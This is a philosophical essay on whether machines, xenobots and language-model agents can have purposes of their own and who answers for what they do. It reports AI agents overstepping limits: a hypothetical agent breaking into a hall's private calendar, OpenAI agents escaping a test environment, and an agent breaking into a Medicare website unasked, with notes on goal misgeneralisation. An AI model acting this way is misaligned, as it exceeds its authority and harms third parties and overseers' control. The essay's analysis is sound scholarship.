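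How we describe the coin runner depends on whether we look at its history or its present behaviour. Its habit of going right survived training because it led to coins, so by Butlin's standard, which is based on that history, it seems to be making a mistake when it runs past one. Langosco and colleagues look at what it does now and say that it is competently pursuing something else. Dennett might say that there is no further fact about which description is right, as he said of the frog that swallows a lead pellet.

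### Animals did not choose their drives either

A defender of priority can reply that all this learning serves a reward that somebody else chose. Popa gives a careful version of this reply in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Popa grants that AI systems have a kind of agency, but argues that people set the systems' goals through the research that produces them. Any goals a system appears to set for itself are only sub-goals that serve the ones its designers chose. Animals differ because we can attribute survival and reproduction to them as goals of their own. Popa's main concern is moral responsibility, which on this view remains with people.

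The claim about sub-goals does not fit all the experiments. Langosco and colleagues trained another program in a maze with half as many keys as chests. It needed keys to open the chests, and they rewarded it only for opening chests. When they changed the maze to have twice as many keys as chests, the program often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It had learned to collect keys as a sub-goal, but it kept collecting them when doing so no longer served the goal its designers had chosen.

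It also isn't enough to object that the program did not choose its own reward, since rats don't choose to find food rewarding and babies don't choose to want company. Langosco and colleagues compare their programs to people, who care more about things like food and love than about the genetic success that evolution selected for, and we don't usually conclude from this that a woman's love for her husband is not really hers.

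The objection might instead be that an engineer chose the program's reward, whereas nobody chose the rat's. Dog breeding makes this difference look less important. Shepherds bred collies to herd sheep, and a collie in a family garden will sometimes try to herd the children. The shepherds' choices help to explain why the dog has this urge, but the urge is the dog's and not the shepherds', who had no interest in those children.

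A better reply is that the collie already had a life of its own, which the breeders altered. Without its urge to herd, it would still look for food, avoid pain and want to go outside, whereas the runner would not be trying to do anything without what it learnt from its reward. The collie's other drives also help to keep it alive. Hunger usually comes when an animal needs energy, but getting or missing a coin leaves the runner no better or worse off.

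This is a real difference, but it concerns what rewards do for a system, not who chose them. Even in animals, rewards don't always match needs. Rats will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but gives them no energy. An engineer could also reward a robot for keeping its battery charged. She would have chosen the reward, but reaching the charger would help keep the robot running, whatever else she wanted it to do. The robot would still be very different from a collie, because it would not make or repair its battery, its motors or any other part of itself.

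## Robots built from frog cells, and whether something made can have its own purposes

In 2020, researchers in the United States announced that they had built small moving robots entirely from frog cells. People usually call them xenobots, after *Xenopus laevis*, the African clawed frog. Xenobots are artefacts because people make them on purpose, and their builders hope later versions will deliver drugs or clean up pollution. But unlike the parts of an ordinary robot, a xenobot's cells make their own proteins and close their own wounds. If xenobots have their own purposes, the priority argument's strong conclusion, that nothing people make could have such purposes, is false.

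### Designed by computer and carved by hand

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, used a method much like the one that produced NASA's bent antenna. Their program evolved virtual bodies from two materials, passive skin and contracting heart muscle, and scored each body by how far it moved in ten simulated seconds. The researchers ran this search 100 times, then threw out designs that failed when the timing of the muscle contractions varied, and designs with gaps so small that growing tissue would close them.

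To build a xenobot, the researchers took stem cells from very young frog embryos, separated them and let them clump together again. They carved the clump with fine forceps and a hot wire, and added cells that would grow into heart muscle. Frog skin grows cilia, tiny beating hairs that can move tissue through water, and the researchers suppressed these so that only the muscle could move the xenobot.

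Six xenobots of one design moved in the direction the simulation had predicted. When the researchers turned them upside down, neither they nor the simulated ones got as far, which suggests that the design affected how they moved. Xenobots survive for days or weeks without food, and they heal well. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* describes an experiment in which xenobots that had been cut about halfway through closed the wound within 15 minutes, and none died.

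### Swimmers that make more swimmers

The next year, *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021) described work with a simpler kind of xenobot, a ball of about 3,000 cells that swims with its cilia. The researchers put 12 of these balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog stem cells. As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles. A pile of at least 50 cells could stick together, grow cilia over five days and start to swim. When the researchers moved these new swimmers to a fresh dish of loose cells, the swimmers sometimes made piles too. No swimmers formed in dishes that contained only loose cells.

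In four out of five trials, the balls produced one new generation, and in the fifth they produced two. Each generation was smaller than the last, until the offspring were too small to swim. A computer search for shapes that would keep the process going longer found a C, whose narrow opening catches loose cells. C-shaped parents produced two, three and four generations in three trials, although a fungal infection cut the first trial short. Three trials is not many, but the C shapes reached four generations with 91 loose cells per square millimetre, while the balls needed 150 to reach two.

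It is debatable whether the xenobots were copying themselves. The C-shaped parents produced ball-shaped offspring, so they did not pass on the feature that the computer had designed. Von Neumann's self-copying machine duplicates its own description. Kriegman and colleagues say that no part of a xenobot clearly corresponds to that machine's constructor, copier, controller or blueprint. In *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2023), Joshua Bongard, one of the four builders, says that "the shape is the tape", because a xenobot's shape determines how it gathers cells. If so, the C-shaped parents did not copy their tape. The offspring could swim because frog cells stick together and grow cilia, which the loose cells could already do before any xenobot touched them.

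Bongard told Grow by Ginkgo (2022) that the team had tried to avoid the word "reproduction" because "replication" was less controversial. One reason to avoid "reproduction" is that parents usually contribute some of their own material to their offspring (Science News, *Tiny living machines called xenobots can create copies of themselves*, 2021), whereas a xenobot contributes none. In this respect it is more like von Neumann's machine than like a frog.

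The process also needed a lot of help from the researchers, who supplied the loose cells and picked the largest offspring to be the next parents. Douglas Blackiston, who built the xenobots, calls it "a fragile process". According to Pioneer Works' *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?*, some developmental biologists complained that xenobots were only a new name for animal caps, pieces of embryonic frog tissue that biologists had studied for decades. Blackiston agrees that the simplest xenobots are animal caps, but not the carved ones with heart muscle.

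### Whether xenobots act

A sterile mule pursues its own goals, so xenobots might too, even if they do not really reproduce. Their builders are doubtful. Blackiston does not consider them organisms, and says their cilia and muscles behave like "windup toys". Sam Kriegman admits that a xenobot sometimes seems to take an interest in an object and go back to examine it. But he points out that a bundle of motors with no senses can behave the same way, and that nobody has found a mechanism by which a whole xenobot senses something and adjusts its movement. *Wetware network-based AI*, however, attributes both agency and goal-orientation to xenobots.

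Kriegman's point is a serious problem for that view if an agent has to regulate what it does by a standard of its own. A bacterium tumbles less when it is getting closer to food. As far as anyone knows, a xenobot does nothing comparable and just swims until its energy runs out. Bioethics Today's *Living robots* adds that xenobots seem to lack the integrated self-maintenance typical of organisms. They live on yolk left over from the embryo. A normal frog embryo also lives on yolk before it can eat, but it is growing a mouth and a gut.

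More recent experiments do little to change this. *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (Le, Blackiston and colleagues, 2026) analysed 155 recordings of xenobots that had received an electrical pulse. Long pulses stopped the xenobots and short ones left them moving, but pulse length did not affect which way they turned. This shows that people can partly control xenobots, but it does not show that they control themselves.

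In *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks*, Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) put cells that would become neurons inside similar balls of frog tissue. The neurons grew connections and became active, and these "neurobots" moved in more complex ways than balls without neurons. The researchers could not match patterns of neural activity to particular movements, partly because no two neurobots had the same wiring. If later neurobots used their neurons to find food, the case for calling them agents would be much stronger.

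*A Matter of Time* recommends asking which parts of a xenobot's organisation people engineered and which parts it produces itself. People engineered its shape and the position of its muscle, while its cells heal damage and grow cilia. The cells have a good claim to be agents on the organisational account, but nobody made them. So today's xenobots are not a clear counterexample to the strong conclusion, though some farmed organisms are clearer ones.

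### Turkeys and planned children

Breeders have given commercial turkeys such large breasts that most of them cannot mate without human help. These birds exist because people want to eat them, and they would soon die out without people. But a turkey that crosses a barn to get grain does so because it is hungry. The farmer also wants it to eat, but for a different reason, and the slaughter that meets the farmer's goal is a disaster for the turkey.

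Parents can have plans for a child too. Adam Nash was born in the United States in 2000, after his parents chose an embryo whose umbilical cord blood could treat his sister's inherited disease. They also wanted another child, but even if they had cared only about the blood, Adam would still have cried for milk because he was hungry, and grown up to have plans that had nothing to do with his sister.

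So a living thing can have its own purposes even if it was made to serve somebody else's plan or is owned by someone. If the farmer sells the turkey, its hunger is still the turkey's, not the buyer's. Likewise, if a machine had goals, the fact that someone owned it would not show that the goals were really the owner's.

A defender of priority might object that nobody *made* Adam or the turkey the way people make watches. Breeders only choose which birds mate. This is a reasonable objection to the examples, but it changes the argument. The problem with machines would then be that people assemble them from things that were not already alive, rather than that they serve other people's plans.

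### Agency that people did not make

Michael Levin, another of the xenobots' builders, describes cells as a material with "its own agenda" in Scientific American's *These Researchers Used AI to Design a Completely New ‘Animal Robot’*. In *Biological Robots*, he says the team added nothing to the frog cells and only freed them from the influence of the rest of the embryo. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* describes human cells doing something similar, forming swimmers after lining people's windpipes for decades.

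This supports the reply that any agency in a xenobot is inherited from living things. On this view, the builders are like someone who trains a vine over an arch, deciding where it grows but not giving it the ability to grow.

The reply is probably right about where the cells' abilities come from, but it does not follow that a whole made of cells could only have the cells' goals. Adam's ambitions are not those of the egg and sperm he came from. Similarly, if a future neurobot looked for food, that goal might belong to the neurobot as a whole, which people would have designed.

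Another problem for the reply is the living system built from scratch that Nicholson was willing to credit with its own norms. If chemists assembled a working bacterium from ordinary chemicals, they would have copied the design from life, but no living thing would have passed its agency to it. As with Swampman, it is hard to believe that an unusual history alone would stop the cell from looking for food. It seems better to say that agency usually comes from living things but does not have to.

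### Bongard and Levin on the old contrast

Bongard and Levin (2021), in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines*, argue that the contrast between machines and organisms relies on an outdated idea of machines. People could once say that engineers design machines while organisms evolve, but computers now evolve robots and jet engines. Nicholson had described machines as clearly specified, efficient and easy to take apart and reassemble, but modern neural networks are often inefficient, and even their creators struggle to explain them by examining their parts.

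Bongard and Levin propose a continuum instead. You have to push a 200-kilogram block of aluminium to move it, but a robot of the same weight may need only a signal, and a person may need only a good reason. They accept that some differences between animals and machines remain for now. An animal's cells pursue their own goals and sometimes turn against the whole, as in cancer, while a machine's parts rarely do. But Bongard and Levin expect engineers to build machines like this too.

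They are right that neither a thing's material nor its history is enough to classify it. But an organicist, who thinks that organisms differ in kind from machines because of how their parts form a whole, can accept most of their examples. Nicholson's main contrast was between serving one's own ends and serving someone else's. A trading program that nobody can understand may still make money only for its owner. The continuum does not help either, because knowing that a homing torpedo responds to faint signals does not tell us whose goal it is pursuing. The two ends of a continuum can also be really different, as noon and midnight are.

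Their own definition of a machine fits the priority claim surprisingly well. They define it as a system that increases or automates "an agent's ability to effect change on the world". By this definition, xenobots and domesticated animals are machines, so some machines, such as sheepdogs, obviously have purposes of their own. But we can understand the definition only if we already know what an agent is, so agents come first in explanation, even though the same thing can be both an agent and a machine.

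### Rats with electrodes and robots with neurons

Bongard and Levin think hybrids make the contrast even harder to maintain. Even if only living tissue can have preferences, they say, a system that joins living tissue to electronics will presumably have preferences too.

However, a hybrid need not be a new agent. In 2002, researchers steered rats through obstacle courses by stimulating their brains with electrodes. The rats were still the ones moving and seeking rewards, and the electronics changed what they sensed and wanted. Likewise, a woman who gets a pacemaker doesn't become a second agent. Treating such devices as ways for an existing organism to interact with the world is often simpler, and engineers who want to help people may do better to build these than new agents.

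A hybrid is more plausibly a new agent when its living and artificial parts sustain each other. Researchers in Britain have used rat neurons growing in a dish to steer a small wheeled robot. The robot did nothing to help feed the neurons, so the two did not form a self-maintaining whole. If the robot had to find nutrients for the neurons, and the neurons had to steer it towards them, it would be more natural to say that the hybrid was looking for food.

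### Self-maintenance without life

Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that an agent does not have to be biologically alive. Tomczyk uses the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, which requires an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, be the source of its activity and follow its own norms. Tomczyk thinks that a person closely coupled to a computer can form a single system that meets these conditions, even though the system as a whole is not alive.

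Tomczyk's other example is groups, whose members produce norms that shape what the members do. John Mingers objects that groups do not produce their own members, who can leave or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had tried to avoid this difficulty by saying that a social system consists of communications, which lead to further communications. But Mingers replies that Luhmann doesn't explain how communications arise from what people do.

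Even if Tomczyk is right that such systems are agents, they do not show that agency is possible without life, because, as Tomczyk acknowledges, living people are responsible for meeting the conditions in both cases. A car with a driver can avoid a pedestrian, but this does not show that a car can do so with nobody and nothing in control. Tomczyk leaves wholly artificial agents to be treated separately, but allows that someone may build one.

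Some engineers are working on the abilities it would need. *Robot Metabolism* (2024) is about machines that grow by consuming other machines, and *Robotic Budding* (2026) is about physical self-reproduction in robots. A hypothetical robot could take motors and circuits from abandoned machines to replace its own as they wear out. It would search harder when its motors were failing, and it could replace any of its parts, including those that do the searching and repairing. On the organisational account, there would be a strong case that it was looking for motors for its own sake, whatever its engineers had wanted.

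It seems to matter more that the robot's own activity keeps it going when its parts wear out than whether those parts last an hour or ten years. Someone who thinks only living things have purposes might object, following Nicholson, that machines, unlike organisms, survive being switched off. But an engineer could remove this difference by using parts that decay quickly, and it would be odd if that change gave the robot a purpose.

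## An AI agent built on a language model, and whose goals it pursues

Suppose Marta runs an amateur choir and asks an AI agent to find a hall for its concert on 12 June for less than £400. The agent searches the web, compares prices, writes to three halls and reminds the one that doesn't reply. It is built on a language model, a program that produces text, and other software turns some of this text into actions such as sending an email. The agent does nothing to keep itself in existence, so on the organisational account it has no goals of its own. But it makes plans that nobody gave it, so it is hard to say whose goals it is pursuing.

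### How the agent gets its goals

A language model first learns to predict human writing. Developers give it the beginning of a passage, and it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The usual measure of its error is:

error = −ln p

Here p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. For the passage "The choir sang in the church", the error is 3.9 if the model gave "church" a probability of 0.02, and 0.7 if it gave it 0.5. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the error slightly smaller, and repeats this with other passages. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, estimate that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learnt from the equivalent of about two million books.

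Most of the people who wrote this text had goals. They wrote recipes so that others could cook, and letters of complaint to get refunds. A model that predicts such writing well will tend to produce text that fits these goals too, which is why Barandiaran and Almendros call its output "purpose-structured". When it receives a message saying that Marta's choir needs a hall, it can continue with the steps a person would take to find one, even though none of those writers wanted her choir to have a hall.

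Developers then train the model to give the kinds of answer they prefer. Typically, people rate its answers, and reinforcement learning makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Other models can do some of the rating. In one method, people mark each step in many solutions as right or wrong, a second model learns to do the marking, and its marks then serve as rewards for the first. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to teaching a machine to recognise good steps in recipes and then using it to train a cook. The people who did the original marking may not know what the trained model will eventually produce.

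Some developers also write down principles for the model. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, then learns from the rewritten versions. Later, another model judges its answers by the same principles and supplies the rewards. If the principles include honesty, Marta's agent may refuse to get a discount by pretending that the choir is a charity.

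Finally, Marta supplies the task, and the agent divides it into smaller ones. A bare language model keeps nothing from one use to the next except the text that people or programs give back to it. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and has to leave himself notes. The agent's software keeps such notes. A note might read "Remind St Luke's on Thursday", even though no human has thought of doing so.

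| What the agent aims at | Main source | Is there an identifiable human author? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the usual steps to hire a hall | Human text | No, because millions of writers contributed |
| Writing polite and thorough messages | Training on preferred answers | Partly, because developers chose the method and people rated examples |
| Not lying to get a discount | Written principles | Yes, the people who wrote them |
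| Finding a hall for less than £400 | The user's task | Yes, Marta |
| Reminding St Luke's on Thursday | The agent's plan | No, though it serves Marta's goal |

The reminder is easy to reconcile with the priority argument. On Nahas's account, its purpose is to get Marta a hall, because her goal explains why the agent sends it. But suppose St Luke's keeps its bookings in a private calendar, and the agent finds a way into it to check whether 12 June is free. Although this would also serve Marta's goal, she would be horrified, and the developers' principles forbid it.

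Fourie, who thinks that all the ends of AI systems are extrinsic, explains cases like this by pointing out that people impose ends on an AI system at several levels, whereas a bed has only one imposed end. Computer hardware is the material for a model, the model is the material for a service, and the service belongs to an institution. The ends imposed at these levels may conflict. Fourie also uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. Just as a saw must be made of something hard if it is to cut wood, a system needs things such as information or access if it is to complete a long task. Fourie concludes that subgoals of this kind are normal features of imposed ends, which people should expect and manage, not faults they can remove. Other apparent subgoals arise by accident, when a system's training, a user's request and the system's surroundings combine in a way that nobody planned.

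This is a plausible account of where the agent's goals come from, but it weakens step 3, the claim that a machine's purposes are those of its makers or users. If Marta's wish for a hall conflicts with the developers' wish for lawful behaviour, often no person decides which prevails, and the outcome depends on how the model processes its instructions. We can trace both goals back to people without knowing which one the agent will pursue.

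### What a language model lacks

Xabier Barandiaran co-wrote the best-known definition of minimal agency, which requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings, be the source of its interactions and follow its own norms. He and Lola Almendros now apply it to language models.

They find it hard even to say which thing would be the agent. It might be the text that the model is processing, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it is running. None of these makes or maintains the others. The model also has nothing at stake, because it will not stop existing if Marta's choir has nowhere to sing. Its developers chose the measure of error used to improve it.

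Barandiaran and Almendros are less strict about the condition that a system must be the source of what it does. A bare model only reacts to its input, like a ball rolling down a hill. But an agent writes plans that become part of its next input, more like a ball that can reshape the hill as it rolls. They therefore think that agents built on language models partly meet this condition but fail the other two.

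On the organisational account, their conclusion seems right, but one piece of their evidence is out of date. They say that a language model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look. Models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1 (2025), often detect an error in the middle of a calculation and start again. But detecting errors does not make the standard the model's own, since a proofreader can find mistakes in a contract without caring whether anyone signs it.

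A defender of machine agency could appeal instead to Barandiaran's view that a network of habits can maintain itself and have its own norms. Suppose Marta's agent runs for years. Its notes contain an instruction to keep a diary of the choir's business, and each entry includes a reminder to write another. This looks a little like the smoker's craving. But a habit usually fades without practice, whereas a file stays on a disk whether or not the agent does anything. If an engineer made the notes expire unless the agent renewed them, the agent would be somewhat closer to meeting the definition, although it would still depend on other people for its electricity and hardware.

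### Jaeger's three differences

Jaeger argues more broadly that no algorithm is an agent. In his view, organisms make themselves, and their first goal is to keep doing so. An algorithm has goals only because someone outside it supplied instructions, data and a target. It acts "on behalf of an agent, or it does not act at all". Jaeger thinks modern training hides this dependence by specifying the target very indirectly, but doesn't remove it.

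Jaeger also argues that a cell is embodied in a way that a computer is not. Engineers design computers so that the same hardware can run many different programs, and they can erase a program and reload it later without harming it. A cell has no such division between hardware and software. Its DNA carries instructions for making enzymes, and some of these enzymes read and copy the DNA, as if a program continually built the computer that runs it. Jaeger says that putting a language model into a robot would not remove this difference, because people would still have to supply the robot's sensors and motors.

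This seems to be more a restatement of the point that computers do not produce themselves than a separate reason. A system can be an agent even if someone could copy or pause it, since if someone could copy Marta, she and her copy would both still be looking for a hall.

Jaeger's third argument depends on the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. A chess program operates in a small world, because the rules specify every legal move and what counts as winning. Organisms live in a large world, where most problems are vague and information is often missing or misleading. Before an animal can solve a problem, it has to work out which features of its surroundings are relevant. It cannot do this by searching through all the possibilities, because it would first have to decide which ones to include, which is the same problem again. In Jaeger's view, organisms can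 escape this regress because their needs make some things relevant to them, whereas nothing is relevant to an algorithm because it has no needs.

He therefore expects algorithms to do well at defined tasks, such as chess, scheduling and long mathematical proofs, but not to compete with people at tasks that require common sense or dealing with ambiguity. If anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, he thinks it will come from a biological laboratory.

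### Having a goal and being good at pursuing it

Jaeger's predictions do not follow from his account of where an algorithm's goals come from. Relevance depends on the goal, even when the goal is someone else's. Marta's nephew may hate choral music and still be able to find his aunt a hall, because he knows that the number of seats matters and the colour of the curtains probably doesn't.

Jaeger could answer that the nephew has common sense only because some things have mattered to him in his life. Even if that is true, there may be other ways to get common sense. A language model learns from what people wrote about things that mattered to them, and it might pick up much of their sense of relevance without needing anything itself. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) treats intelligence and the ability to generate goals as independent. On this view, language models are highly intelligent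 but generate no goals, while the tiny worm *C. elegans* generates its own goals with very little intelligence.

AI systems have recently proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Jaeger had already counted long proofs among the tasks that suit algorithms, so this does not refute him. Vague, everyday tasks are a better test of his view. In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Customers talked it into giving discounts, it sold metal cubes at a loss, and it once promised to deliver orders in person. Jaeger would have predicted roughly this. But later in the year, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money.

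Barandiaran and Almendros had a different worry about long tasks, which was that small mistakes would accumulate when no person was there to correct them. If an agent gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing 50 steps is:

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

They called the performance of agents an open question. Since then, agents have become able to complete long programming jobs with little supervision, partly because they test and repair their own work, so a single mistake no longer ruins the job.

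Jaeger's most doubtful prediction is that algorithms would rely on people to "mediate their effect on the world". He considered it extremely unlikely that a general AI with the wrong goals would escape the environment that people had set up for it. Today's systems may not count as general, but in July 2026, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

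In a later paper, *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) say that algorithms cannot solve problems that their rules do not already encode, "explicitly or implicitly". This claim is harder to check, because if an agent succeeds at an unfamiliar task, we can always say that its training had implicitly encoded the solution. No result could count against the claim unless we had an independent way of telling what the training encoded.

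None of this undermines Jaeger's claim about whose goals an algorithm pursues. A torpedo that always hits its target no more has a goal of its own than one that usually misses. But the results do mean that a system with borrowed goals may still be capable, so we cannot conclude from its capability that its goals are its own.

### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi agrees with the sceptics that language models do not understand anything, but he still calls them agents. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he presents them as a new form of agency, which we have separated from the intelligence that successful action used to require. According to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's notice for one of his lectures, these systems act effectively without intention or genuine reasoning.

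Whether this is a substantial claim depends on what Floridi means by an agent. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier quotes a 2004 definition by Floridi and Jeff Sanders, on which an agent is anything that is part of an environment and initiates some change in it. Floridi and Sanders admit that this definition does not distinguish a person from an earthquake. Van Lier objects that "agent" then means no more than "cause".

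The objection works against the definition, but Floridi and Sanders also proposed three criteria that exclude earthquakes. An agent and its environment must affect each other, the agent must be able to change its state without an immediate outside stimulus, and it must be able to change the rules by which it does so. Marta's agent arguably meets all three, because its software can wake it on Thursday and its notes change how it responds to the next email.

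Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, thinks these criteria are still too weak. An octopus's tentacle meets them, but it is not an agent, because we can make sense of what it does only by considering the whole octopus. Figà-Talamanca argues that attributing agency to AI systems faces a similar difficulty. This seems convincing for the reminder to St Luke's, which makes sense only because Marta wants a hall. It is less convincing if the agent breaks into the calendar. Knowing the agent's task and what it had already tried would help us predict that, but knowing what Marta and the developers wanted might mislead us.

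Van Lier also objects that a language model is not an example of acting without intelligence, because it does not act alone. Someone has to write a suitable prompt, read the result and correct it. The real agent is therefore the person and the model together, and the person is intelligent. This fairly described how people used chatbots in 2023, but it fits less well when an agent works for hours while its user is asleep. Van Lier expected that such systems might come, and suggested that we should then ask whether anything is really "up to" them. An automated laboratory, for example, can choose which chemical to test next, but only among experiments its robotic arm can perform. Van Lier leaves open whether to call such a laboratory autonomous or just highly automated.

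Barandiaran and Almendros reverse Floridi's phrase "agency without intelligence". They think language models are closer to intelligence without agency, because the models contain so much of what people have collectively written and have no concerns of their own. Much of this disagreement is about words. Floridi says these systems have agency because they can do things successfully, while Barandiaran and Almendros deny it because nothing is good or bad for the systems themselves. Marta's agent could fit both descriptions.

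### Degrees of agency

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes that each system has a profile made up of how goal-directed and autonomous it is, how directly it can affect its surroundings, how well it can plan ahead, and whether it can act for reasons. Describing this profile is one way to avoid a dispute over whether to call the system an agent.

Marta's agent does better than a thermostat on nearly all of these. It can plan for Thursday, and if she asks why it rejected the town hall, it can say that the town hall costs £600. That may not have been its real reason, since a model can produce a convincing explanation that had nothing to do with its choice. A bacterium cannot plan for Thursday or explain itself, but unlike the agent, it works to keep itself alive.

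This description is more useful than calling both of them agents, or neither. But the word "autonomy" can hide the original dispute. Marta's agent has a lot of autonomy if the word means working without supervision, but Barandiaran and Almendros use it to mean living by norms that one has produced oneself. The agent has no autonomy in that sense, and more abilities will not give it any.

### Believing, wanting and playing a part

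The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some language-model agents have beliefs and desires. Their main examples come from a simulated town that researchers built in 2023. Each inhabitant was an agent with a written description and a growing record of its observations and plans. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited other inhabitants, who passed on the news, and five turned up. Another agent, Maria, asked Klaus to go with her. The researchers had written that Maria had a crush on Klaus but had not told her to invite him.

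Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the leading theories of belief and desire support their conclusion. Isabella's stored plan does what a desire normally does, since it combines with her information about the town to produce behaviour that makes the party more likely. The case is even simpler on Dennett's interpretive view, because we can predict that Isabella will invite people if we treat her as wanting a party, while trying to predict this from the billions of numbers inside a model would be hopeless.

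The obvious objection is that Isabella is a character. Emma Woodhouse wants to find a husband for Harriet Smith, but only in Jane Austen's novel, and a language model might similarly be producing a story about someone who wants a party. This may be the best way to think of Isabella, whose party took place only in a simulation. It is harder to think of Marta's agent this way, because the caretaker at St Luke's has received its emails and will have to answer them.

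People may also be too ready to see beliefs and desires in anything that talks. Macrine argues that, until recently, fluent conversation always came from a living body, so our brains treat it as a sign that we are dealing with an agent. We go on responding this way even when we know we are talking to a machine. So Marta's feeling that her agent wants to help is very weak evidence that it does. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument does not rely on such feelings. It would also apply to an agent that booked halls without ever chatting to anyone.

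If Marta cancels the concert and forgets to tell the agent, it keeps looking for a hall. We can explain its behaviour by the goal in its notes, although Marta no longer has that goal. The agent differs here from the coin detector in Panama, whose errors depend on its users' current plans, because the agent's goal has a physical record that keeps guiding what it does. But the heating in an abandoned house also keeps working after everyone has stopped wanting it to. If that persistence doesn't give the heating a goal of its own, the agent's persistence doesn't give it one either.

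On interpretive views, language-model agents already have goals, and it doesn't matter much who gave them those goals. On the organisational account, they have no goals of their own, but not because of who made them. The two sides disagree about whether something can have a goal only if something is at stake for it.

### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents from the Australian parliament. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian institute. Without being asked to, it then broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and ITPro reports that the research was part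 of an internal test. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

The task came from the people who set the test, but as far as anyone has reported, no person came up with the plan to break into this particular website. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "our models took actions we did not intend".

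The American philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems carry the intentions of the people who make and use them, and so are not neutral objects. A designer builds a system to behave in certain ways, and a user then runs it for some purpose. The system's behaviour therefore has a kind of intentionality that always depends on the designer's and the user's. Johnson concluded that computer systems have a place in morality but are not moral agents, because they lack the mental states needed to intend anything.

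Floridi and Sanders defend nearly the opposite view. They hold that an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil, whether or not it has a mind. They distinguish accountability, which means being the source of some harm, from responsibility for it. A search-and-rescue dog, for example, can save someone's life, though to the dog it is only a game. People can modify, disconnect or delete a harmful program without supposing that it is guilty of anything.

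Johnson's view can apply to the breach even though nobody intended it, because she does not have to say that someone intended every result. OpenAI was both the maker and the user. Its staff wanted answers to questions about Australia, built an agent that would keep trying to find them, and ran it without the usual safeguards. These choices are a good reason to hold the company answerable for what the agent did while trying, though they do not explain why it went to one website rather than another.

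Floridi and Sanders can describe this part of the story more naturally by saying that the agent met an obstacle, tried something else and caused the harm. That description helps the engineers who have to stop it happening again. But their account of the agent's accountability does not address much of what angered the Australian government. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It did so by emailing a mailbox for public tip-offs, and staff at the Australian agency took almost 36 hours to start dealing with the email. People made these decisions and mistakes, and that would still be true if the agent were as conscious as we are.

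Some philosophers fear that machines like this create a responsibility gap. Van Lier explains this as a situation where nobody has enough control over what the machine does to take responsibility for it. The gap is narrower than it looks in the Medicare case, because people chose to run the agent, connect it to the internet and let it work without anyone watching closely enough to stop it. The fact that nobody chose the website doesn't excuse them, just as a man who lets go of a loaded trolley at the top of a steep street isn't excused by having no control over which car it hits.

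There may still be a gap in the criminal law. According to ITPro, an Australian taskforce will consider whether anyone committed an offence and whether the law is suited to AI. Laws against breaking into computers usually require a person to have intended the access, and perhaps no person did. Parliament could close this gap without deciding whether the agents have intentions, by requiring companies to control their agents and penalising those that don't.

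### Whether the word "agent" shifts the blame

Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, notes that AI researchers often call a program an agent without assuming that it has an inner life or moral responsibility, whereas philosophers usually mean more by the word. Someone who reads that an "agent" hacked a government website could easily misunderstand the word.

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, suspect that this confusion suits the companies. If people come to believe that AI models act by themselves, they may blame the models when something goes wrong, rather than the firms that built them. They point out that grammar can help create this impression. In some languages, including Samoan, a speaker can mark the one who acts on something with a special particle, while English makes it easy to leave the actor out. OpenAI's statement made "our models" the subject,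 although "our" also shows whose models they were.

In this case, nobody seems to have proposed blaming the agent instead of the organisations involved. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said the company had taken far too long to report the breach. Cyprus Mail reports that the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected it. But this is only one incident, and everyone knew which company had built and run the agent. Blame could be easier to shift if one firm had made the model, another had turned it into an agent and a third had set it to work.

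But denying that a machine is an agent can shift blame too. A gun manufacturer may say that guns are only tools, and that the person who pulls the trigger is responsible. An AI company could use the same argument against Marta if her agent broke into the calendar at St Luke's. She had only asked for a hall, and she knew far less than the company about what the agent might do.

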